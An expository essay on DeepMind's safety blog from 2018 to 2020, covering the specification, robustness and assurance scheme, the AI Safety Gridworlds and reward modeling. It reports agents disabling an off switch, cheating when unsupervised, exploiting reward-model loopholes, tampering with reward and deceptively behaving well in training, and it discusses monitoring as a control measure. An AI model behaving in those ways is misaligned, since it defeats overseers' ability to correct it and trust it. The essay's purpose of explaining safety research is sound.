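# The DeepMind Safety Research Medium blog, 2018 to 2020, and the readers it reached

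## The blog, its two audiences and the evidence available

DeepMind Safety Research is a blog on Medium, a general publishing platform. The safety team at DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, opened the blog in September 2018 to explain technical work more briefly and plainly than in its papers. "Safety" here means the study of how to build learning systems that pursue their designers' intended purpose and that people can monitor and correct. The same ideas also appeared in machine learning papers and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum ("the forums"), where researchers and amateurs posted and debated much of the early work on the problem.

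Most of the posts were short explainers that presented the ideas of a paper or research programme to people who had not read the work. Such a post would teach little to people who already knew the arguments, and people who did not know them might never come across it. The first two years of posts give partial evidence of how far the team overcame this problem.

### The launch and the posts

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind research scientist who writes on the forums as "Vika", announced the blog on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). The announcement consists of two sentences and a quotation from the blog's opening post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Ortega and Maini divide technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance (roughly, defining the right purpose, withstanding disturbances, and monitoring and controlling the running system).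 They write that later posts "will broadly fit within the framework outlined here", though they expected their views to change. The announcement named no intended reader. The blog's writers described their intended readers most clearly later, mostly when forum readers complained.

Five explainers from the next nineteen months are well documented:

- 27 September 2018: *Building safe artificial intelligence*, by Ortega, Maini and others in the team. This is the classification itself, and it does not summarize any single paper.
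- 20 November 2018: *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The paper of the same name is by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, who had submitted it the day before.
- March 2019: *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*. It covers two papers, the second version of the one on relative reachability and the one on attainable utility preservation. Both propose penalties for needless disruption.
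- August 2019: *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Marcus Hutter. The research is that of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*.
- 21 April 2020: a post with nine authors, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*. It introduces a known problem and has no new paper of its own.

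DeepMind published the last of these on its main site, which listed it alongside posts on breast cancer screening and on restoring the voices of people with speech impairments. The same list includes a safety post from December 2019, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*. Readers could therefore find the team's work without visiting Medium.

Other posts are harder to confirm. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019), dated 28 February 2019, introduced a graphical method that the tampering research later relied on. The paper probably had a companion post, but the evidence is indirect. About two years later, Everitt, Carey and colleagues looked back on that first group of papers in a text they cross-posted to LessWrong from the safety blog. The same names often recur. Everitt, for example, worked on the reward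 modeling paper, the causal diagrams, the tampering paper and the specification gaming post, so the blog was mostly the work of a small group of people returning to connected problems.

### Reinforcement learning in one room

Most of the research behind these posts concerns reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. An agent is the system that chooses the actions, such as a program playing a game or a robot moving around a house.

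Take a cleaning robot that earns one point for each item of rubbish it drops in its bin. The rule that awards the points is the reward function. It assigns a number to states or actions, and in doing so it defines the robot's task. The robot begins with more or less random movements. The training algorithm makes movements that led to points more likely, and after many rounds the robot has a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that scores well. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

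G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant reward count for less than immediate reward. For a short job one can set γ to 1 and simply add up the points.

Suppose the room holds ten items, each takes a minute to collect, and the robot works for an hour. If it cleans the room and stops, it scores 10. If it empties the bin back onto the floor each time it finishes, which also takes a minute, it scores 55 and leaves five items on the floor. The robot hasn't malfunctioned, since the second policy is better by the only measure used in training. Researchers call this specification gaming because the robot satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

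The same example illustrates the other problems on the list. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to a crisp packet, it loses no points, so training doesn't discourage the breakage. This is a side effect, a disruption that the task did not require. If the robot can reach its own points counter, it might raise the number without touching any rubbish, which is reward tampering. One proposed remedy is reward modeling, which replaces the handwritten rule with a learned one. People give feedback on the robot's behaviour, a program learns a reward function from that feedback, and the robot then trains on that function.

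### Who was reading in 2018

The Alignment Forum was also new. It officially launched a few weeks after the blog, and Rohin Shah (2018) reported the launch on 5 November in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, an issue of his regular digest of alignment research. The founders wanted a single online hub where researchers could discuss the whole field and newcomers could catch up. Only members could post, but every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could respond. Shah wrote that the forum would open with several weeks of daily instalments from three series, on embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about), value learning, and iterated amplification. Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's scheme for alternating between making a system more capable, for instance by splitting a task among copies of it, and training an efficient system on the result.

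Readers with that background judged a new text by what it added. One example is the discussion under Krakovna's forum entry for the November 2018 post, *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018). Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, opened it by asking whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's agenda. Another commenter pointed out that the Medium text linked to iterated amplification. Wei Dai knew that, and replied that the puzzle was whether the team was "proposing anything new", given the word "new" in the title. Neither commenter discussed whether the post explained the idea well.

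Researchers who published at machine learning conferences, by contrast, wanted a theorem or an experiment, and many had never encountered the older arguments about misaligned AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already found one way to address them. It presented safety as a matter of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and offered five practical research problems. It sorted these by origin: a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, or trouble during learning. Two of the five, side effects and reward hacking, became subjects of DeepMind explainers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter), a 2018 conference paper, still called the safety of general-purpose AI an "emerging field" and offered an accessible collection of references to it. Since the field needed such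 a guide, most conference-goers had probably not read its literature.

The DeepMind authors later said which of these readers they were writing for. When forum commenters found little new in the tampering paper, Everitt replied that the intended audience was "researchers more familiar with RL than the safety literature". Everitt added that the known solutions were scattered across papers that used different formalisms, and that part of the aim was to write down the community's "folklore" so that new people could get up to speed. *Specification gaming*, the 2020 post, was also aimed at machine learning researchers, especially in RL, according to a comment by one of its authors under the forum copy. The commenter called it an accessible introduction and did not claim that its concepts were new. These replies are good evidence of what the authors intended, but weaker evidence of what RL researchers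 actually knew, because the authors were defending their work against people who had found it familiar.

The two audiences overlapped. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and also answered Wei Dai on LessWrong. Everitt had been commenting on the forums while publishing at conferences. The forums also served as a kind of informal peer review. In 2020 Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of two papers on tampering there and asked for feedback, a few weeks before they planned to circulate them more widely. The audiences differed in what they expected of a text, and one person could hold either set of expectations depending on where the text appeared.

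Linkposts connected the two settings. A linkpost is a forum entry that links to a text published elsewhere, often with an excerpt, and opens it to comments. Krakovna's launch announcement was one. Linkposts brought the explainers to forum readers but also moved the argument about them onto the forum, so an RL researcher who reached the Medium page through a search engine or a colleague's email might not see the objections.

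### Attention, engagement and uptake

"Reaching" a reader can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Attention is the weakest sense of reaching readers, meaning only that people saw the post or voted for it. The launch announcement had 43 points of karma (LessWrong's vote score) by October 2025, and the reward modeling linkpost had 34 at around the same time. These scores do not count readers, because the site gives more weight to votes from established users, and a vote on a linkpost does not prove that the voter followed the link.

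Engagement means that somebody responded to the content with a comment, question or objection. A post can attract attention without any engagement. The launch announcement had the higher score of the two but no comments, while the reward modeling entry had twelve, including three by Jan Leike, the paper's first author, and two by Christiano. It is unclear whether the commenters were responding to the post or to the paper. Wei Dai asked about section 4.3, and another reader was confused by an analogy to complexity theory in section 3. Those section numbers come from the paper, so these readers may have used the post mainly to find it.

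Uptake, the strongest sense, means that somebody used the material by citing it, reusing it or building new work on it. An early case came from outside both audiences. On 12 November 2018, a mailing list for system safety engineers was discussing machines that meet the letter of a specification but defeat its purpose. In *AI and safety*, Alexander (2018), a lecturer in high integrity systems engineering at the University of York, told the list that the DeepMind blog called the two sides of this gap the "revealed" and the "ideal" specification, and linked to the first post. Alexander added that the problem was not unique to machine learning, or even to software. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) gave a workshop talk on penalties for side effects, and in their slides they credited the Medium post by title for an illustration of how such penalties can go wrong.

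Both of these can be traced to an explainer, but citations usually cannot. Scopus had recorded 50 citations of the reward tampering paper by April 2026, but that number doesn't show whether any of the citing researchers found the paper through the post. Self-citations also need to be discounted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) lists "Ortega et al., 2018" among the problem descriptions it builds on. That is apparently the blog's first post, but Maini worked on both texts, so the reference shows continuity within the team and nothing about outside readers.

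### What the record can show

The comparisons between explainers and research are based on texts outside Medium: the authors' forum announcements and replies, passages that they or their commenters quoted, DeepMind's own site, the papers, and newsletter summaries. These sources are good evidence of what the authors were trying to do and how forum readers took it. They are much weaker evidence of what a post left out, because something missing from the quoted passages may still appear elsewhere in the post.

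The evidence also overrepresents forum readers, because they leave dated comments. A conference researcher might read an explainer, learn from it and cite only the paper, leaving no trace of the post. A shortage of evidence about those researchers is therefore weak evidence that the posts didn't reach them. Some of the best-informed commentators were also close to the team, or became so. By late 2020, the Alignment Newsletter carried a notice that Shah worked at DeepMind and was giving personal views.

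## September 2018: specification, robustness and assurance

Specification, robustness and assurance, the three areas in Ortega and Maini's opening post, are easiest to tell apart when a single system fails in more than one of them.

### Two blackouts at a power company

Arnold and Toner (2021) illustrated the first two areas with an invented power company, Enercorp, in *AI Accidents*, a brief for policymakers. Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Enercorp uses software called OptiVolt to choose which of its generating plants run. OptiVolt predicts profits minute by minute, using live data such as weather forecasts and economic trends. It starts plants when it predicts a profit and shuts them down when it predicts a loss.

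One day an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. Within seconds OptiVolt shuts down several large plants and the region loses power. This is a robustness failure because bad input caused the blackout while OptiVolt's objective stayed the same.

Enercorp then adds a filter for obviously wrong data. More than a year later, a heat wave drives up prices, and the new version shifts production rapidly between plants to exploit local price differences. Its algorithm does not account for wear, so the commands push the turbines past their physical limits, and dozens fail in the fifth week. This is a specification failure because the data were correct this time, but the objective left out something Enercorp cared about.

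Arnold and Toner define an assurance failure as one where people cannot adequately monitor or control the running system. Better assurance could have limited both blackouts. In the first, staff had only seconds to step in, so Enercorp would have needed an automatic hold on any order to shut several large plants at once. In the second, they had weeks, and a gauge of turbine stress with a manual override might have been enough. The data filter did not protect the turbines, and a better objective would not have helped with the false data, but monitoring and control can help with either fault, and even with one nobody has diagnosed yet.

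### What designers want, write down and get

The post distinguishes between ideal, design and revealed specifications, and these terms have spread more widely than most of its content. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, which here means that the mug arrives in reasonable time and nothing breaks. The design specification is the proxy that the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does once deployed.

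The same three levels also occur without machines. Rudner and Toner describe managers who want employees to understand a topic and require everyone to attend an annual training session, but the employees attend and mostly ignore it.

Rudner and Toner thank Maini for feedback but don't cite the DeepMind post in their endnotes. Alexander took "revealed" and "ideal" from the DeepMind blog in the email to safety engineers. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a later DeepMind paper, credits Ortega and Maini with "ideal" and "design" and defines misspecification as the gap between the two. All three terms therefore go back to the post, though Rudner and Toner's definitions may not match its wording.

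The middle level is useful because it separates two reasons for a bad result. Let V(π) measure how well a policy π does by the ideal specification. Write π\* for the best policy by that measure, π_D for the best policy by the design specification, and π_T for the policy that training produces. Then

V(π\*) − V(π_T) = [V(π\*) − V(π_D)] + [V(π_D) − V(π_T)]

The left side is the whole shortfall. The first bracket is the part caused by writing down the wrong objective, which better training cannot reduce. The second bracket is the part caused by pursuing the written objective imperfectly. It can be negative, because a system that is bad at maximizing a faulty objective sometimes does less harm than one that is good at it.

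Alexander's message skipped the middle level, design, and named the gap between ideal and revealed, which also includes training failures. Earlier in the same discussion, Matthew Squair had described the gap between ideal and design when he recalled Nancy Leveson's advice to judge safety against what people desire, since the specification can always be wrong. The difference hardly matters in a two-line email, but an engineer who wants to know whether to rewrite the objective or retrain the system needs all three terms. Leveson's advice also shows that safety engineers already had the underlying idea, so the post mostly gave them a set of names.

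### From five problems to nine small worlds

DeepMind's scheme had two forerunners. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Side effects and reward hacking (the robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no mess) would count as specification problems in the 2018 scheme. The robot might also put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while learning to mop, or bring habits that suit an office onto a factory floor. Both would count as robustness problems.

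Their remaining problem, scalable oversight, is harder to classify. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. Asking the office staff about lost items would settle most cases, but they would not want to be asked every few minutes. The designers know what they want and can recognize it, but checking takes up too much of people's time. One could call this a difficulty in conveying the specification or in monitoring.

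In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic, Krakovna, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) sorted safety problems by a formal test instead of by judgement. A gridworld is a board, here at most ten cells by ten, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R\*, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. A problem is one of robustness if R and R\* are identical, and one of specification if they differ. The paper has nine worlds for eight problems because reward gaming has two.

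| Problem | World | The difficulty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Off-switch | A cell on the route freezes the agent half the time; a button disables the freezing | Specification |
| Side effects | Pushable box | The short route pushes a box where the agent can't retrieve it | Specification |
| Absent supervisor | Punishment tile | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Specification |
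| Reward gaming | Boat race; tomato watering | The agent can collect reward without racing or watering | Specification |
| Self-modification | Whisky and gold | A flask gives 5 points and makes most later moves random | Robustness |
| Distributional shift | Lava | The edge of a lava lake shifts by one cell between training and test | Robustness |
| Adversaries | Friend or foe | A friend, a foe or chance decides which of two boxes holds the reward | Robustness |
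| Safe exploration | Island | Water destroys the robot, and it must stay dry even while learning | Robustness |

In the off-switch world, for example, reaching the goal earns 50 points, every step costs one, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the worlds, says the direct route takes eight steps and the detour past the button takes twelve. On the direct route the agent scores 42 if nothing interrupts it and −100 if it freezes, an average of −29. If it takes the detour and presses the button to disable the switch, it scores 38 every time, which is 67 points more than that average. However, Leike and colleagues count only uninterrupted episodes towards performance, and on those the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38.

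The researchers trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They ran 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. In the specification worlds, both algorithms mostly followed the reward function. Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, and they did no better in the box world or the two reward-gaming worlds. They differed in the off-switch world, where A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow's policy was indifferent to interruptions.

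Rainbow is an off-policy algorithm, so it estimates the value of the best available behaviour even when something else determines what the agent does. Leike and colleagues had to adjust their code so that Rainbow learned from the move that the interruption forced on the agent instead of the one it had selected. Freezing then did not lower the estimated value of the direct route. In the equation above, Rainbow's second bracket is negative because a perfect reward maximizer would have pressed the button and scored worse on the hidden measure. Being off-policy hurt Rainbow in the whisky world, where it valued the position after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so the agent drank. When the team gave Rainbow an on-policy learning rule, which accounts for the agent's actual behaviour, it learned to avoid the flask.

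Results in the other robustness worlds were uneven. A2C handled all three rooms of the friend-or-foe world almost optimally. Rainbow and A2C both learned to cross the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. In the lava test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

The specification worlds grade an agent by a measure it never sees, which can seem unfair. Leike and colleagues accept that these algorithms had no mechanism for handling such problems. But they argue that real objectives are often wrong, so they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They suggest learning the reward from people as one way to do this.

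They also conclude that specification should probably come first. An agent gains reward by becoming more robust, so training tends to reduce robustness problems, but a faulty reward function gives the agent no reason to correct it. This argument holds while an agent is still learning from its failures. It is weaker for the lava world, where the agents encountered the shifted lake only after training, and for any system whose first serious failure is irreversible.

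### What assurance added

Assurance gave a category to safety work that had no place in the two-way split. Leike and colleagues had left out interpretability (working out how a trained system reaches its outputs) and formal verification (proving mathematically that it will behave within set limits) because they found these difficult to turn into gridworlds. A more basic obstacle is that their test compares two functions, and seeing inside an agent changes neither. They recognized the gap and warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but never prove that there is none.

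The post also moved interruptibility from specification to assurance. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had mentioned shutdown only in a parenthesis, while discussing side effects. By 2017 interruptibility was the subject of the first gridworld and was classed as a specification problem. If assurance means monitoring and controlling a running system, an off switch is one of its basic tools, and the research question becomes wider. The gridworld is about how to train an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. An operator also needs to know whether the switch works, who may use it, and whether anyone will notice in time that it should be used. Engineers can also put the button where the agent can't reach it, a solution that the gridworld rules out by design.

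But the incentive to disable the switch remains, so the problem now belongs to two areas, and possibly three. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* treats R and R\* as equal in the off-switch world, and safety there as purely a matter of behaviour. Under the 2017 test, that would make interruptibility a robustness problem.

### Who took up the scheme, and whom they credited

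On the forums, Vika's entry for the post received votes but no discussion. The trade press covered the post. Most of the people who used the scheme, however, had to explain a field to others.

The clearest case is CSET, whose introductory series is built on the three categories. Its overview defines assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. This is narrower than DeepMind's definition, which also covers control, since someone may understand a system but be unable to stop it. Arnold and Toner, who kept both monitoring and control in their definition, refer readers to CSET's overview for more detail. In an endnote to *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET credits Ortega and Maini's post and a list of fellowship topics at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, as the sources of its categories. The categories had changed again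 by then, because the analysts searched a map of scientific papers for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, replacing specification and assurance with a particular line of research from each.

In *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020), Francis Rhys Ward credited DeepMind by name. Ward had worked at York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a safety engineering group. He was writing for two groups that both used the phrase "AI safety": engineers who certify real autonomous systems, and researchers concerned with systems more capable than people. He thought specification, robustness and assurance were a step towards applying safety engineering to increasingly powerful AI.

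DeepMind used "assurance" for one of its three areas of safety, but engineers use the word more broadly. Wang and Englander, in *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, written for the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, define it as "justified confidence that the system will perform as expected". Ward likewise describes the engineers' usual method as setting safety requirements and producing evidence that the system meets them. In that sense, assurance covers all three areas, including evidence that the objective is right and that the system withstands disturbances.

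Citations in machine learning papers from outside DeepMind are harder to find. The reward modeling paper and *Alignment of Language Agents* both came from the company. The best outside example is a literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers into eight types of risk, "building on DeepMind's categorization". The review took its basic structure from DeepMind's blog, but left out forum writing such as LessWrong's.

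Their counts also give some idea of how useful the third area was. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, which fall under robustness. Lack of monitoring came second, ahead of misspecification, and its most cited papers include tests of interpretability methods. The 2017 split had no category for these papers. The ranking is a weaker guide to what researchers thought most important, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for forms of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in a large older literature on noisy data.

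### Where the areas run together

Ward warned that the three categories are "not cleanly disjoint". Careful readers of the scheme have put learning from human feedback in different categories, even though they agree on what the technique is. Leike and colleagues present it as a general approach to specification problems, and Rudner and Toner list it among the ways to avoid misspecification. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use a paper on training language models with human feedback as an example of work on "lack of control enforcement", which sounds much more like assurance.

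The line between specification and robustness is no clearer. Pushmeet Kohli, who led another safety team at DeepMind, told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, that training examples only partially specify the behaviour people expect. If a slight change to a picture of a school bus makes a classifier label it an ostrich, that can be called a robustness failure. On Kohli's account, it is also a failure to meet the full specification, most of which nobody wrote down. Kohli's team worked on present-day systems, while its sister team worked on future, more general ones. Kohli thought that value alignment and consistency with a specification were similar problems at a basic level.

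A learned goal that differs from the reward causes more trouble. Google DeepMind (2022) called this goal misgeneralisation, where a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. This can happen even when the specification is correct. Suppose Enercorp had written a flawless objective, but the coastal plants were always the best ones to run in the training data. OptiVolt might learn to keep the coastal plants running, get a perfect score in training, and then skilfully keep them running when a storm made that the wrong choice.

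This is a robustness problem by the 2017 test, because R and R\* are the same. But it doesn't look much like the lava world, where agents ran into walls and lost both competence and reward. It also undermines the argument that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because that argument depends on the agent trying to get more reward, and this agent has learned to pursue something else.

Deception is the hardest problem to classify as specification, robustness or assurance. A system with the wrong goal might behave well in training because this keeps its designers from changing it. The closest gridworld is the absent supervisor, which Leike and colleagues compare to the diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests and to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn". They count it as a specification problem because the agent escapes the penalty when nobody is watching. Applying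 the penalty in every episode would fix that gridworld, but not a system that already has the wrong goal and passes every episode of training. Designers would have to catch such a system through monitoring, which its good behaviour defeats. The problem belongs partly to all three areas, but this classification gives researchers little guidance on where to start.

### The division of 2025

According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects. Shah, Irpan and colleagues organized the risks by a different principle in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which set out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their co-authors included Everitt, Krakovna and Shane Legg, who had all worked on the gridworlds.

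The new division sorts risks by who, if anyone, is acting against the developer's intentions. In misuse, the user is. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it will. Structural risks arise among many people, organizations and systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues chose these groups because each needs different countermeasures, but they say the list "is not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave things out. Ortega and Maini had hoped for a "useful categorisation" broad enough for future research.

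Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In the case of Enercorp's blackouts, the false data would also count as a mistake under this scheme, and so would the broken turbines, provided OptiVolt had no idea that its commands would wreck them. If OptiVolt did in some sense know and ran the turbines to destruction anyway, the case would be misalignment, which most of the paper is about. The difference between a bad input and a bad objective, which was central in 2018, no longer decides how a failure is classified. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because, they argue, ordinary engineering practices such as testing can greatly reduce them.

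*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the paper, groups specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment under misalignment. This gives deception a clear place, and nobody has to decide whether the fault began in the reward or in the learning. But the grouping relies heavily on the word "knowingly", and Shah and colleagues admit that they use a very expansive notion of knowledge, including an "instinctive" bias picked up in training. An investigator would find it much harder to establish what OptiVolt knew about turbines than to check its objective for a missing term about wear.

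Shah and colleagues still include monitoring and control, but as remedies. To address misalignment, they first try to train a system with the right goals and then, in case that fails, treat it like an untrusted insider in a company, with restricted access and constant monitoring. They also still use the word "assurance", as the heading for their work on checking defences against misuse. That work covers stress tests and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), so their use of the word is much closer to what York's engineers already meant by it.

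## November 2018: the reward modeling agenda

The experiments in "AI Safety Gridworlds" suggested that training alone would not fix a faulty objective, and the paper proposed learning the reward from people. In November 2018 Jan Leike and five co-authors, three of whom had also worked on the gridworlds, developed that proposal into a research programme.

### The problem and the loop

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* starts from what it calls the agent alignment problem: how to build agents that do what their user intends. The formal version is the ordinary RL set-up without the reward. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation, such as a camera image, but no reward to measure how well it is doing. The definition doesn't specify how the user communicates with the agent, which could be by demonstrating the task, scoring attempts or choosing between them. A solution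 is a policy that does what the user intends. The room alone can't determine the right policy for a cleaning robot, because two people with identical rooms may want different things (one wants a bare floor, the other wants the piles of paper left alone).

The proposed solution is reward modeling. A robot makes a few attempts at a task, and the user watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give the preferred clips higher scores, and an RL algorithm trains the robot to maximize this predicted reward. As the robot's behaviour changes, the user compares new clips, so the reward model improves while the robot is still learning. The same loop also works with other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations or examples of the finished result.

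Earlier experiments had already used this loop on simulated robots and Atari games, and the new paper was about extending it to tasks such as software engineering or running a business. Leike, Krueger and colleagues saw several advantages in keeping the reward model separate from the policy. The user doesn't have to watch everything the agent does, which matters because an RL agent may need weeks of play to learn one Atari game. If the agent behaves badly, engineers can check whether the reward model gives the wrong scores or the policy fails to earn high ones. The user also doesn't need to know which of a thousand movements led to a good result, because the RL algorithm works that out.

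### Two assumptions

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* states the two assumptions the programme depends on. One is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled examples.

The other is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gave the example of being able to tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, without being able to do one. If this holds generally, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves. It fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer "yes" takes as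 much work as answering. The authors think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" aims to solve all specification problems together, including off switches, side effects and absent supervisors, rather than one at a time. The supporting argument is a short existence proof. Let H be the set of all histories (complete records of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as intended. A reward function can give the agent a reward every few steps if its history so far belongs to H, and no reward otherwise. If H isn't empty, any policy optimal for this reward function produces behaviour from H.

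The proof shows only that a suitable reward function exists. It would also work for a set of histories in which the robot smashes every vase. The paper says that practical questions remain, including whether a reward model can represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data. The first assumption presumes that the answers to these questions are yes, so the proof cannot support it.

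### Challenges, remedies and trust

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists five challenges, any one of which could prevent the method from scaling, and ten approaches that might help.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't label enough behaviour on a realistic budget | Existing video and text; feedback in ordinary language; separate feedback on details and on the whole |
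| Feedback distribution | The reward model misjudges situations unlike those it learned from | Feedback throughout training; estimates of the model's uncertainty |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds a loophole that scores well | Feedback throughout training; agents that search for loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | An assistant sends an email that it should never write | Feedback on hypothetical events; planning ahead; blocking certain actions |
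| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right, but the agent fails to learn what it rewards | Adversarial training; estimates of uncertainty |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* estimates the cost of one of these remedies. All films over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database run to an estimated 500,000 hours. If annotating an hour of film takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour, labelling them all would cost about $50 million. The paper also explains why blocking an action can work better than a large penalty. An agent may accept the penalty if it expects to earn more reward later, particularly if it has found a loophole.

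Reward hacking includes exploiting loopholes in a reward model. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" called the question of whether reward models can avoid such loopholes in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". The term also covers tampering with the reward process, the subject of the August 2019 post. In one Atari experiment, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted.

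Leike described a case of this to the Future of Life Institute. In the game Hero, a player gets points for shooting spiders. The agent stood close to a spider, began to fire and then turned away, so the shot missed. The reward model gave reward as if the shot were about to hit, so the agent kept doing this. A person who is still giving feedback can notice the behavior and correct the reward model. Hero was also one of the games, along with Beamrider and Q\*bert, in which a learned reward matched the real score well, so a good match on average doesn't rule out a loophole that an agent can exploit.

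"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also suggests testing, interpretability, formal verification, theoretical guarantees and careful design as ways to check whether the method has worked. For instance, designers could split the policy into one part that writes a readable plan and another that carries it out, so that the user can approve the plan first. The paper expresses the hope that such methods could eventually produce "safety certificates", evidence that would convince a third party. But it describes a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for deep learning, and warns that a proof of correctness against a learned specification is only as good as that specification. The September post calls this kind of work assurance, and Leike said in the interview that reward modeling would leave both robustness and assurance to be solved.

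### When the user can't judge the result

The basic loop fails if the user can't tell a good result from a bad one. For example, a proposed computer chip may be too complicated for even an expert to understand as a whole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* addresses this with recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate an agent trained on a harder one.

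Leike used the chip to explain the procedure to the Future of Life Institute. The user lists what matters about the chip, such as its speed and how hot it gets, then trains a separate helper agent to report on each item. If the user can't judge the report on heat either, the user trains more helpers for that task, and so on down to tasks that a person can judge directly. Training starts with those tasks and works upwards. A reward model then learns to predict what the whole tree of people and helpers would conclude, and its predictions serve as the reward for the chip designer.

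The paper gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so helpers summarize the plot, check the spelling and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel. The list of aspects to check has to be complete, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. An agent designing a computer chip may produce one that is fast but too hot to use if no helper checks heat. The paper suggests training one agent to propose the list and another to point out what is missing.

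"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also considers whether errors accumulate when agents help people evaluate other agents. If each level of helpers preserved 95% of the accuracy of the level below, about 77% would remain after five levels (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The result could be better if helpers caught one another's mistakes, or worse if the agent above them learned to exploit those mistakes. In December 2019 Leike said that the team hadn't done much work on this question and that the recursive part was "basically only in the idea stage". Good test tasks were scarce because they had to be too hard for people to evaluate but easy enough for the agents of the time to perform.

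Leike gave a shorter example in a comment under Vika's forum entry. One agent proposes a plan. A second agent names the plan's largest weakness. A human decides whether it really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or rejects the plan. Write x for the plan, y for the objection and φ(x, y) for "plan x passes after the human has considered objection y". The planner wins if φ(x, y) is true, and the critic wins if it is false. The planner's aim is therefore to make the following statement true:

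∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In words, there is a plan x that passes for every objection y. The human hears only one objection, so the verdict covers all of them only if the critic is good enough to pick the most damaging one. Suppose a plan is open to two trivial objections and one fatal one. A perfect critic always names the fatal one, so the plan fails, but a weak critic may name a trivial one and let the bad plan pass.

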